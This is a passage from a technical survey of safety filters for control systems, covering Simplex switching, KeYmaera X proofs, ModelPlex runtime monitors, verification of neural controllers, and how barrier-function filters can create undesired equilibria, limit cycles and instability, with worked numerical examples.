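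A common form of the rule uses only the state and assumes the worst-case command. If the policy can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² and the cycle is 0.1 seconds, the right-hand side is 0.61 m at 4 m/s, so the backup policy takes over at 4.61 m. If the switch takes another 0.1 seconds, the margin has to cover both periods, and the distance grows to 5.23 m. A rule that uses the actual command can switch later, and would let the vehicle coast until 4.4 m.

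The filter can safely hand control back as soon as the same condition holds again, but Hess and colleagues warn that this can cause chattering. For example, a vehicle at 4.55 m and 4 m/s would brake for two cycles and return to the policy at 3.6 m/s. If the margin for handing back is twice the margin for taking over, the vehicle brakes to 1.6 m/s first. The proof still holds under the stricter rule because the policy gets control only in states where the original condition holds. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be stable as well as safe before switching back.

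The proof also assumes that the rule and the backup policy run in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating system fault can crash either one, which leaves the machine unprotected however good the switching condition is.

For linear backup controllers, designers can compute R as an ellipsoid by convex optimisation, much as they do for the terminal set of a predictive filter. R is usually smaller than the largest safe set, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats the description of this region as the limiting factor in the switching logic. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids the advance proof by checking the backup controller's behaviour at runtime, so the backup controller can also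 be a neural network. In one of the paper's case studies, such networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

### Proving an invariant in differential dynamic logic

The argument for the braking rule mixes a program that makes decisions with a vehicle that moves continuously between them. Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a formal language for such mixtures, and KeYmaera X is a theorem prover that checks proofs written in it. A dL model is a small program whose statements include differential equations. For the vehicle, one pass through the program has two parts:

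- ctrl: brake at 2 m/s², or choose any acceleration a that satisfies the switching condition
- plant: let d′ = −v and v′ = a for at most T seconds, while v ≥ 0

The model leaves open which acceleration the controller chooses and exactly how long each cycle lasts. A proof about it therefore covers every policy that respects the condition. The safety claim is the formula

d ≥ v²/4 → [(ctrl; plant)*] d ≥ 0

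The star stands for any number of repetitions, and the brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula means that a vehicle starting in the recoverable set never passes the wall.

Nobody can examine infinitely many repetitions one by one, so the proof uses a loop invariant, here d ≥ v²/4. It has three parts.

1. The invariant holds at the start, by assumption.
2. It implies d ≥ 0.
3. If it holds before one pass through the program, it holds afterwards.

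The third part has a case for each choice in ctrl. Under full braking, the rate of change of d − v²/4 is −v − v·(−2)/2 = 0, so the invariant still holds. This argument uses only the derivative, so it also works for equations that have no closed-form solution. For any other permitted acceleration, the switching condition ensures that the invariant holds at the end of the cycle. Each case then reduces to polynomial inequalities over the real numbers, which software can decide.

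Like forward pre-invariance in hybrid systems, a claim written with these brackets is trivially true of a model that cannot continue. For example, a command to brake at standstill would make v negative, which plant forbids, so the model could not continue. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, prevent this by setting the acceleration to zero once a car has stopped.

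Machine checking rules out gaps like those in the published proofs of two theorems discussed earlier. The 2017 theorem on control barrier functions omitted the condition on the gradient, and the theorem on combining decomposed reachable sets has a counterexample. A sound theorem prover would not have accepted a proof of either. It also checks the many case distinctions and calculations that readers tend to skip. The main proof by Prebet and colleagues, for a car following another, has 21,068 elementary steps, and KeYmaera X checks it in about 15 seconds.

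A KeYmaera X proof still depends on KeYmaera X itself, which could contain errors, and on external software such as Wolfram Engine, which it uses for the inequalities. The proof is also about real numbers, while a computer rounds. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) addresses the rounding and the possible errors in KeYmaera X. It generates executable code from a dL model, carries the proof down to the machine's arithmetic, and uses a second prover to verify KeYmaera X. The guarantee still depends on the physical model being accurate, which the generated program checks while it runs.

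### Turning the proof into a monitor

Mitsch and Platzer (2016) observe in *ModelPlex* that every model deviates from the real world, and that a proof about a model applies to a machine only as far as the machine fits the model. Their method derives a runtime check from the model and proves it correct. The check is a formula of ordinary arithmetic that relates the values before a step to the values after it. If the formula is true, the model has a run that produces the same step, so the safety proof covers that step.

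A controller monitor checks the policy's decision before the machine executes it. For the vehicle, writing a⁺ for the newly chosen acceleration, the monitor accepts the decision if it leaves d and v unchanged and

a⁺ = −2, or d − v²/4 ≥ (1 + a⁺/2)(vT + a⁺T²/2)

At 5 m and 4 m/s, the left-hand side is 1. With a cycle of 0.5 seconds, the right-hand side is 3.19 for accelerating at 1 m/s², 2 for coasting, and 0.94 for braking at 1 m/s², so only the braking command passes. With a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the command to accelerate would also pass, since its right-hand side would be 0.61. Full braking makes the right-hand side zero and passes in every state of the invariant, so the filter always has a permitted command there.

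This is the Simplex rule with a different origin. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex adds a correctness proof for the monitors, their automatic synthesis from the verified model, and a check on the physics. A model monitor performs this last check by testing whether the model allows the observed motion, which for the vehicle means that some t between 0 and T satisfies v⁺ = v + at and d⁺ = d − vt − at²/2.

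The two monitors differ in what a filter can do after an alarm. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) shows that a fallback can repair a violation if the offending action has had no permanent physical effect, as when the filter discards a command before it reaches the actuators. The model monitor can detect a mismatch in the physics only after the machine has moved. Suppose the brakes deliver 80% of what the controller orders. The vehicle is 5 m from the wall, moving at 4 m/s, when it receives the permitted command to brake at 1 m/s². Half a second later it is 3.1 m from the wall at 3.6 m/s, instead of the predicted 3.125 m and 3.5 m/s. The model monitor correctly raises an alarm, but the vehicle now needs 4.05 m to stop with its weakened brakes and will hit the wall at about 1.7 m/s.

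The remedy is to model the uncertainty before proving anything. Prebet and colleagues let the braking force vary between two bounds and the reaction time take any value up to T, and their monitor computes stopping distances from the weakest braking force in that range.

### Learning inside the monitor

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) use both monitors to supervise an agent while it learns, a method they call justified speculative control. At each step, the model monitor checks whether the last transition fits the model. If it does, the agent may choose only actions that pass the controller monitor; otherwise, it may choose any action.

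If the model describes the environment accurately, the agent provably visits only safe states, even during training. The proof does not depend on the learning algorithm. Shields on finite models share this property, but this method works directly with continuous states and differential equations.

They tested this on a simulated cruise control that learned to follow another car. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policy from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. A policy trained without the monitors crashed from 10,492 of them, while the one trained with the monitors never crashed. The theorem doesn't cover how well the car follows, though, and the policy trained with monitors followed poorly. It lost the car ahead in 12,375 cases and followed it steadily in only 473, compared with 72 for the policy trained without monitors.

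Fulton and Platzer defend lifting all restrictions after a mismatch by arguing that a restriction derived from a wrong model has lost its justification, and that the agent might need an action the model forbids. In the braking example, this would allow the policy to accelerate just when the brakes had turned out to be weak. A designer can instead apply the backup policy, which is also unproven in that situation but is at least designed for safety.

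Fulton and Platzer simulated mismatches by shifting the car's relative position at random. With a 5% chance of a shift, the policy trained with the monitors crashed from 5 starting states, compared with 10,561 for the unrestricted one. They then rewarded the agent for returning to states that fit the model. With a 50% chance of a shift, this reduced the crashes from 41 to 34, which is too small a difference to be strong evidence that the reward helps.

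### Proofs for neural controllers

A monitor condition can also serve as a specification for the policy. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, check whether the loop invariant contains any state in which the network's command would fail the monitor. If a network verifier proves that there is none, the network is safe for an unlimited time without a monitor. The verifier needs the network's weights, so the policy can no longer be treated as a black box. Both proofs stay manageable because the theorem prover does not have to analyze the network and the network verifier does not have to analyze the motion over time.

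The largest case study examined networks with six hidden layers of 45 neurons each that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Teuber and colleagues analyzed eight cases, one for each previous advisory, and assumed that the other aircraft was in level flight. They proved two cases safe, in 0.28 and 0.35 hours. The other six were unsafe, and listing all the regions with unsafe advice took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per case. In one example, the network told the pilot to climb, then reversed its advice, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. When the other aircraft was not in level flight, even the two safe cases had counterexamples. A smaller case study on cruise control took 47 to 300 seconds.

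Prebet and colleagues applied the method to a highway simulator in 2025. Their first network failed verification, which took 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions of unsafe behaviour. They trained a second network on more emergency braking and reduced it to two layers of 16 neurons, because verification time grows exponentially with network size. It drove 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash. In 1.9 hours, the verifier nevertheless found 11,059 unsafe regions that the test runs had missed, and simulations started from these regions produced thousands of crashes.

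Runtime monitoring was much easier than proving the network safe. The first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when the car ahead braked hard and the controlled car's brakes were at their weakest. It did not crash in any run when either a monitor substituted braking or a shield restricted the network to permitted actions, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5.

### How closely real software fits the model

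The same study shows that a simulator can differ substantially from the model it is supposed to match. In the simulator's original configuration, the action "brake" lowered a target speed, and the car accelerated if the target was still above its current speed. Prebet and colleagues had to change the configuration before their proof applied. Some crashes then still occurred although the car braked as the proof required. These came from the simulator's coarse time steps and disappeared with finer ones. The network caused almost all the other crashes.

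The mismatch also affected the monitors. A full model monitor would have switched off justified speculative control in most states, so Prebet and colleagues replaced it with a check that the state was inside the invariant. They still had to loosen the speed bounds, because the simulator occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range. The original theorem does not cover these adjustments, though they may be sensible.

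*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) measured how well a dL model fits Autoware, an open-source driving system, using its conventional steering and speed controllers. The model describes a vehicle that steers towards a waypoint. Ishii proved that the vehicle stays in a corridor around the planned arc and that its speed is within a target range whenever it reaches the waypoint. A second theorem, on progress, shows only that some sequence of permitted commands leads to the waypoint, not that the controller will choose it.

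Ishii then checked recordings from 163 simulated driving tasks, cut into about 2,000 to 2,800 segments for each of two simulators. With tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, 84% of the segments met all the model's conditions in the simpler simulator and 77% in the more detailed one. All of these segments reached their waypoints. With a position tolerance of 0.05 m, the shares fell to 64% and 44%. The proof does not cover the remaining segments, though some of them also reached their waypoints. Ishii ran the checks on recorded data and left using them to intervene during a drive for future work.

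## How a filter can keep a system safe and destabilise it

A nominal controller that takes the machine to its target from every starting state may fail to do so behind a filter. Let V be a Lyapunov function of the unfiltered loop, f̃ the motion that the nominal controller alone would produce, and Δu the correction that the filter adds to the command. Then V changes at the rate

V̇ = ∇V·f̃(x) + ∇V·g(x)Δu

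The first term is negative everywhere except at the target. But the filter chooses Δu to satisfy a condition on h that does not involve V, so the second term can be positive and larger in magnitude than the first. The machine may then stop short of its target, circle forever or drift away without limit, all while staying in the safe set.

### Resting points on the boundary

A robot moves in the plane at whatever velocity its controller commands. Its target is the origin, and the nominal velocity at (x₁, x₂) is (−x₁, −x₂), which points straight at the target. A round obstacle with a radius of 1 m is centred at (2, 0). If the robot approaches along the x₁ axis from the far side of the obstacle, it ends up at (3, 0), where the nominal velocity is 3 m/s directly into the obstacle. The filter cancels the part of the velocity that points into the obstacle, which here is all of it, so the robot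 stops.

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* gives the general condition for such undesired equilibria. Under a CBF-QP filter, a state x* that is not an equilibrium of the nominal loop is an equilibrium of the filtered loop if and only if

h(x*) = 0 and f̃(x*) = δ·g(x*)g(x*)ᵀ∇h(x*) for some δ < 0

The vector ggᵀ∇h is the direction in which the filter's correction moves the state. The nominal motion must therefore point directly opposite to the correction, so that the two can cancel. The equilibrium lies on the boundary because an active filter makes h change at exactly the rate −α(h), and this rate must be zero at rest. In the example, ∇h at (3, 0) is (2, 0) and the nominal velocity is (−3, 0), so δ = −1.5. At (1, 0), on the target's side of the obstacle, δ is +0.5, so the nominal velocity leads away from the obstacle and the robot does not stop.

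The condition does not contain α, so a designer cannot remove an undesired equilibrium by changing the filter's gain.

The harm from the equilibrium depends on whether it attracts nearby states. Let θ be the robot's angle around the obstacle's centre, with θ = 0 at (3, 0). While the robot slides along the edge, θ changes at the rate 2 sin θ, so any deviation from zero grows. The robot then slides round the obstacle and reaches the target. The equilibrium is a saddle, which attracts states along some directions and repels them along others. Only a robot that starts exactly on the axis behind the obstacle gets stuck.

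Now suppose the nominal controller corrects x₂ six times as fast as x₁, with the velocity (−x₁, −6x₂). It still reaches the target from everywhere when there is no obstacle. Along the obstacle's edge, however, θ changes at the rate sin θ·(2 − 5 cos θ), which is negative for small positive angles. A robot that touches the edge within 66° of the axis slides back to (3, 0) and stays there. The controller lines the robot up with the target before it has advanced far, which puts it directly behind the obstacle, so a robot starting from (10, 5), for example, never gets past.

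*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* proves two results for systems with two state variables in which every undesired equilibrium is either a saddle or asymptotically stable. If the forbidden region is bounded and connected, there is one more saddle than there are stable undesired equilibria. The robot has one saddle with the original controller, and with the modified one it has two saddles, at 66° on either side of the axis, and a stable equilibrium between them. If instead the safe set is bounded and connected, there are as many saddles as stable undesired equilibria, so a system with any undesired equilibrium has a stable one.

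Some of this is unavoidable, because no Lipschitz continuous controller, with or without a filter, can both avoid a bounded obstacle in the plane and reach the target from every safe starting state. A saddle is the mildest form this failure can take, since almost every trajectory escapes it.

Stable traps are more serious, and better tuning does not always remove them. The same paper includes an example with a non-convex obstacle in which a stable undesired equilibrium exists for every nominal controller that stabilises the target. It also reports stable undesired equilibria for a convex safe set. In another example, every point on a straight part of the boundary is an equilibrium for any filter gain and any stabilising linear controller.

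### Circling and escaping

A filtered system may also keep moving forever without reaching its target. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* gives a three-dimensional example in which the obstacle is a ball with a radius of 1 m, 2 m from the target. In the nominal motion, the distance from the axis shrinks at a rate of 6 per second and the distance along the axis at 1 per second, while the system rotates around the axis. With the filter, one trajectory circles forever on the far side of the ball, 0.92 m from the axis. This isolated closed orbit, called a limit cycle, exists for every gain.

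The circle corresponds to the two saddles in the plane, swept around the axis, and like them it repels nearby states on the surface. States inside the circle slide to the stable equilibrium directly behind the ball, and those outside slide round towards the target. In two dimensions, the paper proves that a linear α with a high enough gain rules out limit cycles in the safe set, so every bounded trajectory converges to an equilibrium.

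A high gain also keeps trajectories bounded if the boundary of the safe set is bounded, as it is for a single obstacle. The proof uses a sublevel set of the nominal loop's Lyapunov function that contains the obstacle and the starting states. With a high enough gain, the filter is inactive everywhere on the edge of this set, so the nominal controller keeps the state inside.

If the boundary extends to infinity, the state can escape along it. Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026), in *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems*, give an example that one can check by hand:

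ẋ₁ = 2x₁ + u, ẋ₂ = x₁ + u, with the nominal command u = −4x₁ + x₂

The nominal loop converges to the origin from every initial state. The constraint is that x₂ stays between −1 and 1. At the state (1, −1), the nominal command of −5 would push x₂ below −1, so the filter applies u = −1 instead, which holds x₂ at −1 but makes x₁ grow. To keep x₂ there, the filter must continue to apply u = −x₁, so the constraint always holds while x₁ grows exponentially as eᵗ.

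No other safe controller could stabilise the system from this state. Let s = x₁ − x₂. The command affects both variables equally, so it cancels, and s changes at the rate x₁ = s + x₂. While x₂ ≥ −1, this rate is at least s − 1, so once s exceeds 1 it keeps growing under any controller that keeps x₂ ≥ −1. To bring x₁ back, a controller would have to push x₂ below −1 for a while.

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* states a general version of this argument for linear systems with a single linear constraint, and claims that it holds for any locally Lipschitz controller. This claim is too broad, because the proof assumes that the constraint is satisfied at every moment, and the nominal controller in the example converges by violating it. The result does hold for controllers that satisfy the constraint, including learned policies, and for every type of filter, because it depends only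 on the plant and the constraint.

### The two modes of a linear loop

For a linear plant with one linear constraint, one can calculate much of this in advance. The plant is ẋ = Ax + Bu with a single command u, and the nominal controller u = −Kx gives the stable closed loop ẋ = A₀x, where A₀ = A − BK. The constraint is h(x) = cᵀx + b ≥ 0, with b > 0 so that the target (the origin) lies inside the safe set. We also assume that cᵀB ≠ 0, so that the command acts directly on ḣ.

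With a gain γ, the margin by which the nominal command meets the barrier condition is

ψ(x) = cᵀA₀x + γh(x)

If ψ ≥ 0, the filter passes the command and the loop follows ẋ = A₀x. If ψ < 0, the filter adds −ψ/(cᵀB) to the command, and the loop becomes

ẋ = A₀x − Bψ(x)/(cᵀB) = Ãx + constant, with à = A₀ − Bcᵀ(A₀ + γI)/(cᵀB)

The filtered loop therefore switches between two linear modes, which agree on the surface ψ = 0. In the active mode, a displacement along an eigenvector v of Ã with eigenvalue λ evolves as e^(λt), so it shrinks if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive.

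1. Multiplying à by cᵀ from the left gives cᵀà = −γcᵀ. One eigenvalue is therefore −γ, and it describes how h decays towards zero.
2. Let v be an eigenvector with any other eigenvalue λ. Then λcᵀv = cᵀÃv = −γcᵀv, which is possible only if cᵀv = 0. The eigenvector therefore runs parallel to the boundary.
3. Along v, the state moves as e^(λt) while some command holds h constant. Control theorists call such a λ an invariant zero of the system, and here it is a zero of the constraint.

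The eigenvalues of the active mode are thus −γ and the zeros of the constraint. K also cancels when A₀ = A − BK is substituted into Ã. With one command and one active constraint, the barrier condition alone determines the command, so the nominal controller affects only the times at which the filter is active. In the example by Mousavi and colleagues, the zero is +1, the rate at which x₁ grew.

*Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) proves that some trajectories are unbounded if à has a positive real eigenvalue. It also proves that, if à is invertible, the target is the only equilibrium exactly when à has an even number of positive real eigenvalues. Both results hold for any number of state variables. With a single command, neither depends on the filter's gain or the nominal controller, so a designer with an unstable real zero has to change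 the constraint or add an actuator.

With several constraints, each combination of active constraints has its own mode. Mousavi and colleagues show that the unstable directions of such a mode always run along the boundaries of its active constraints. An unstable mode need not make the state diverge, because the state may soon leave the region where that mode applies. In one of their examples, the state leaves in less than a second and then converges to the target. Their sufficient condition for some trajectory to diverge is that the mode's equilibrium lies in the mode's region and the region extends to infinity along a real unstable direction.

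### Minimum phase

A linear system is minimum phase for a given output if all its zeros have negative real parts. When a controller holds the output of such a system constant, the rest of the state settles by itself. A safety filter similarly controls h, and the rest of the state evolves in response.

The classical theory assumes that the controller drives the output to zero, whereas a CBF filter only keeps h from becoming negative. Choi and colleagues adapt the theory to this difference. They describe the state by the cascade φ₁, …, φ_r of a barrier with relative degree r, together with an internal state q that contains whatever the cascade leaves out. The slack in the barrier condition is

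μ = φ̇_r + γ_rφ_r ≥ 0

If μ is constant, the functions in the cascade settle at values proportional to μ, and the internal state q then evolves as if μ were its input. A CBF is minimum phase under this definition if, once the cascade has settled, some rule that chooses a non-negative μ from the current q makes q converge exponentially to an equilibrium. The policy and the filter can affect the internal state only through a non-negative input.

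The first example from Choi and colleagues has the equations ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u and ẋ₃ = 3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃, with internal state x₃ and the constraint x₁ ≥ 0. The nominal controller brings the system to its target both for a = −1 and for a = 1. With the filter, the system still reaches the target for a = −1, but x₃ grows without limit for a = 1. According to Choi and colleagues, the nominal controller alone satisfied x₁ ≥ 0 in these simulations. The filter intervened only because x₁ was falling faster than the barrier condition permits, and its intervention destabilised the system for a = 1.

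For linear systems with one command, they state that their condition holds if and only if all the zeros have negative real parts. This is right for real zeros, because a positive push cannot stop a growing state that is already positive, but wrong for complex pairs of zeros, whose internal state oscillates as it grows. An example is q̈ = −q + 0.1q̇ + μ with μ = max(0, −q̇). While q rises, there is no push and the swing grows by a factor of 1.17. While q falls, the push brakes the swing and shrinks it to a fifth, so the oscillation dies out. Mestres and colleagues report a three-state filtered loop with an unstable complex pair of zeros that converges from every start, and another that diverges.

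For nonlinear systems, Choi and colleagues prove that the state can stay bounded if the CBF is minimum phase, the internal state converges strongly enough, and the slowest gain in the cascade is large enough. The theorem shows that suitable commands exist, but the filter may not output them.

They illustrate this with a simulated cart that must keep a pole within 60° of upright. If the policy keeps violating the barrier condition, the filter holds μ at zero, and the cart drifts away while the pole stays within its limit. A rule designed to stabilise the internal state stops the drift with a gain of 10 per second, but not with a gain of 2.

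### A car that stays within its sideslip limit and spins

Sideslip is the angle between the direction a car points and the direction it moves. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (Kiss, Mestres and colleagues, October 2026) analysed a filter that limits sideslip to 2° on one side. The model's two state variables are the sideslip and the yaw rate, which is how fast the car turns about its vertical axis. The forward speed is constant, and the only command is the front-wheel angle. The car is stable without steering, so the nominal command is zero. The filter has a gain of 2 per second.

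A negative yaw rate increases the sideslip. To slow the increase, the filter steers in the negative direction. This pushes the front of the car sideways and immediately reduces the sideslip, but it also makes the yaw rate more negative, which increases the sideslip again and requires more steering. The tyres damp the yaw, but with the model's parameters this damping is stronger than the feedback only below 12.9 m/s. The zero of the constraint is the feedback minus the damping. At 10 m/s, the feedback is 12.3 per second and the damping is 24.2 per second, so the zero is −11.9 per second. At 30 m/s, the feedback is 51.9 per second and the damping is 8.1 per second, so the zero is +43.8 per second.

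At 10 m/s, the car returns to straight driving from every starting state. At 30 m/s, the filter creates an undesired equilibrium, a steady turn at 0.63 g with 2° of sideslip and a yaw rate of −11.9° per second. If the car starts with zero sideslip, it recovers only from yaw rates between −5 and 29° per second. It fails to recover from larger positive yaw rates because its own oscillation later swings it back towards the sideslip limit. From starting states outside the region of attraction, the filter keeps the sideslip within 2° but steers ever harder, and the yaw rate diverges. Close to the undesired equilibrium, the error doubles about every 16 milliseconds. On a real car, the steering would soon reach its stop, and the sideslip would then exceed its limit.

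The constraint explains only part of this loss. The argument with s = x₁ − x₂ applies here to a combination of sideslip and yaw rate that the steering does not directly affect. For a car with zero sideslip, the argument rules out recovery under every safe controller only when the yaw rate is below about −119° per second. From −20° per second, for example, a controller with unlimited steering could recover without exceeding 2°. The filter fails there because it makes the smallest correction the barrier condition allows, without accounting for the effect on the yaw rate.

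### The region of attraction in the plane

The car is a special case of a theorem by Kiss and colleagues about stable linear loops with two state variables and one linear constraint. The constraint has a single zero, whose sign determines the outcome.

If the zero is negative, the filtered loop converges exponentially from every starting state, at every gain. If it is exactly zero, the loop still converges from every starting state, but it can return from far away at constant speed, which can take arbitrarily long, so no single exponential rate holds for all starting states. If it is positive, the filter creates a saddle point on the boundary of the safe set, and the region of attraction no longer covers the whole plane.

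The edge of this region depends on the filter's gain and the damping of the nominal loop. If the nominal loop oscillates as it settles and the gain is low, the edge is an unstable closed orbit. Trajectories inside the orbit converge to the target, and those outside spiral away. The orbit reaches the saddle at a higher gain, the transition gain. Above the transition gain, the edge consists of the trajectories that converge to the saddle. If the nominal loop does not oscillate, the edge has this form at every gain. For the car at 30 m/s, the transition gain is 0.155 per second, far below the filter's gain of 2 per second.

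All other trajectories diverge while h tends to zero, except those that run into the saddle or start exactly on the edge. Diverging trajectories that start in the safe set stay in it. The part of the region of attraction that lies in the safe set is always bounded if the nominal loop oscillates. If the loop does not oscillate, this part is unbounded provided the gain is at least the nominal loop's slowest rate of decay, but some safe states still do not recover.

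If the constraint has relative degree 2, the cascade includes both state variables, leaving no zeros. Kiss and colleagues show that the loop then converges from every starting state at every gain. This result applies to a vehicle that uses a linear controller to park 10 m from a wall, with h = d as its barrier, as long as the brakes and engine can deliver every command.

### Three states: oscillation and chaos

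Two stable modes are enough for convergence in the plane, but not with three state variables. Kiss and colleagues give an example in which the nominal loop has eigenvalues −50, −100 and −150, the zeros are −1 and −2, and the gain is 5. Both modes are stable and the target is the only equilibrium, but every trajectory they computed from outside a narrow region around the target converged to a stable limit cycle, so the oscillation persists after small disturbances. They credit Marchese and colleagues with an earlier example of this kind with four state variables.

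This is possible because a stable linear system can move away from its target before it converges. If the loop switches modes at the wrong moments, it keeps repeating the outward part of the motion. A Lyapunov function common to both modes would rule this out, but no quadratic one exists here.

In a second example, the filter creates an equilibrium on the boundary. Trajectories spiral outwards from it along the boundary, leave the region where the filter is active, and return to the equilibrium from another direction. A theorem by Shilnikov shows that such a loop produces infinitely many periodic orbits and chaotic motion. In the simulation, the state repeatedly touches the constraint boundary but never crosses it.

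The nominal loop in this example is already unstable, with an eigenvalue of +0.55, so the filter does not turn a working controller into a chaotic one. Kiss and colleagues show that this route to chaos cannot occur when the nominal loop is stable and has three state variables and the target is inside the safe set. In that case, an undesired equilibrium requires exactly one positive real zero, so the other zero is also real and the trajectory cannot spiral. Their argument does not rule out other routes to chaos.

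### What carries over to a learned policy

The condition for an undesired equilibrium also holds for nonlinear plants and for policies without a stability proof, provided the filtered loop is continuous. Wherever an active filter brings the machine to rest, the state is on the boundary and the motion the policy commands points opposite to the filter's correction. A designer can therefore search for these equilibria by running the network at boundary states, without access to its weights.

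With a single command, the policy doesn't affect where the candidate equilibria are, because the barrier condition determines the command at each of them. At 30 m/s, the car's undesired equilibrium is at 2° and −11.9° per second under any policy that proposes a steering angle above −2.3° in that state. If the policy proposes −2.3° or less, the command already satisfies the barrier condition and the filter leaves it unchanged.

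By the same reasoning, replacing the linear controller with a neural network does not change the active mode of a linear plant with one command, or that mode's zeros, because K cancels. A positive real zero still pushes the state along the boundary for as long as the policy's proposals violate the barrier condition. A good policy could steer the car out of danger before the filter becomes active, but we cannot tell from the eigenvalues whether a particular network does so. With several commands, the filter corrects only one combination of them and the policy controls the rest, so the active mode also depends on the policy.

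Other results require a nominal loop that converges to the target from every initial state. These include the rule for counting equilibria, the exclusion of limit cycles in the plane, and the proof that a high gain keeps trajectories bounded. Without a Lyapunov function for the network's loop, a designer also cannot calculate how high the gain must be.

The theorems that describe the whole region of attraction, or prove convergence from every starting state, apply only when both the plant and the nominal controller are linear. For a nonlinear loop, a designer can linearise at an undesired equilibrium to find out whether it attracts nearby states. For most learned policies, the designer can investigate how far that attraction reaches only by simulation.

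## Filters with a stability guarantee

A designer who wants to prove that a filtered system reaches its target can put conditions on the nominal controller or make the filter enforce convergence. The first option leaves the filter unchanged, but the main results cover only linear controllers on linear plants. The second works for any policy, but it overrides some safe commands.

### One Lyapunov function for both modes

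For a linear plant with a linear nominal controller and one linear constraint, Mestres and colleagues prove that the filtered loop converges exponentially from every starting state if a single quadratic Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx decreases in both the nominal mode, with matrix A₀, and the active mode, with matrix Ã. With three or more state variables, stability of each mode separately does not guarantee convergence.

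This works because the velocity is continuous where the modes meet. Draw a straight line from the target to the current state x, and let t be the fraction of the line on which the filter is inactive. Adding up the changes in velocity along the line gives

ẋ = (tA₀ + (1 − t)Ã)x

V falls under A₀ and under Ã, so it also falls under any weighted average of the two.

If both modes are stable, a common P exists exactly when the product A₀Ã has no negative real eigenvalue, so a designer can check whether P exists without searching for it. Mestres and colleagues also turn the problem of finding P and a nominal controller together into a convex one, which has a solution whenever a suitable pair exists.

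With several constraints, V has to decrease in every mode that occurs. A machine with two commands and ten constraints has up to 56 modes, since none, one or two constraints may determine the command. Mousavi and colleagues derive computable conditions for this case, which prove either that the state converges or only that it stays bounded.

### The positive-real test

*Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (Lawan, Carrasco and Su, 2026) shows that the eigenvalue condition becomes a test on two polynomials when the constraint's relative degree equals the number of state variables. Such a constraint has no zeros, and the eigenvalues of the active mode are the negatives of the filter's gains, −γ₁ to −γ_n, whatever the plant and the nominal controller. Both modes are therefore stable, and only switching between them can prevent convergence.

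Let p(s) be the polynomial whose roots are the eigenvalues of A₀, and let φ(s) = (s + γ₁)⋯(s + γ_n). If the two share no root, a common quadratic Lyapunov function exists exactly when

Re[p(jω)/φ(jω)] > 0 for every frequency ω

where j is the imaginary unit and Re takes the real part. Control theorists call such a ratio positive real. The condition means that the phases of the two polynomials never differ by 90° or more.

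Suppose a vehicle parks 10 m from a wall with h = d as its barrier, its parking controller is lightly damped, with p(s) = s² + 0.1s + 1, and both filter gains equal γ. The real part is positive at all frequencies if 0.2γ > (γ − 1)², so the loop passes the test for gains between 0.64 and 1.56 per second. But Kiss and colleagues proved that this loop converges at every gain. Failing the test therefore rules out a common quadratic function but does not show that the loop is unstable.

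Lawan and colleagues apply the test to the four-state example by Marchese and colleagues. A weak spring connects two 1 kg masses, a force acts on the second, and the constraint limits the position of the first. The nominal controller comes from a standard optimal design, and all four filter gains equal γ. The test passes for γ below 0.91 per second. In simulations that start with both masses 5 m from the target, the first mass converges at γ = 0.8 after the filter intervenes once. At γ = 2 it still converges, but the filter keeps switching on and off and the oscillation dies out slowly. At γ = 4 it diverges without violating the constraint. Divergence begins near γ = 3.25.

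If the safety specification requires γ = 4, the designer can change the nominal controller instead. When the filter is active, it in effect applies its own linear controller. If that controller is used as the nominal one, it always satisfies the barrier condition, so the filter never intervenes. Lawan and colleagues restore convergence with a controller that has half those gains and still passes the test. From the same starting state, however, the half-gain controller requires an initial force of 6,400 N, compared with 5 N for the original. For large γ, the gains grow with the fourth power of γ. On a real machine, lowering γ would probably be more practical, even though the filter would then intervene earlier.

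### Gain, phase and delay margins

These proofs assume that the machine executes the filter's correction exactly. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* calculates how much error the active mode tolerates when the command acts directly on ḣ. A badly calibrated actuator or an approximate solver might multiply the intended correction by a factor σ. The gain margin is the range of σ around 1 for which the active mode stays stable. The phase margin limits the correction's phase lag, and the delay margin limits its delay.

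The effect on safety is easy to calculate. If ψ < 0 is the amount by which the nominal command misses the barrier condition, the scaled correction gives

ḣ + γh = (1 − σ)ψ

The right-hand side is non-negative for σ ≥ 1, so the safe set stays invariant even if the correction is too strong. If it is too weak, the filter violates the barrier condition wherever it is active.

Too strong a correction can still destabilise the system. The preprint's two-variable example has the equations

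ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −2x₁ − 0.5x₂ + u

with the nominal command u = −0.2x₁ − 0.2x₂, the barrier h = 0.5x₁ + x₂ + 1 and a gain of 1. The eigenvalues of the active mode are the roots of

s² + (0.7 + 0.8σ)s + 2.2 − 1.7σ

When σ exceeds 1.294, the constant term is negative, so one root is positive. With σ = 1.5, a system that starts at x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 0 moves away from the target forever, while h stays positive and grows.

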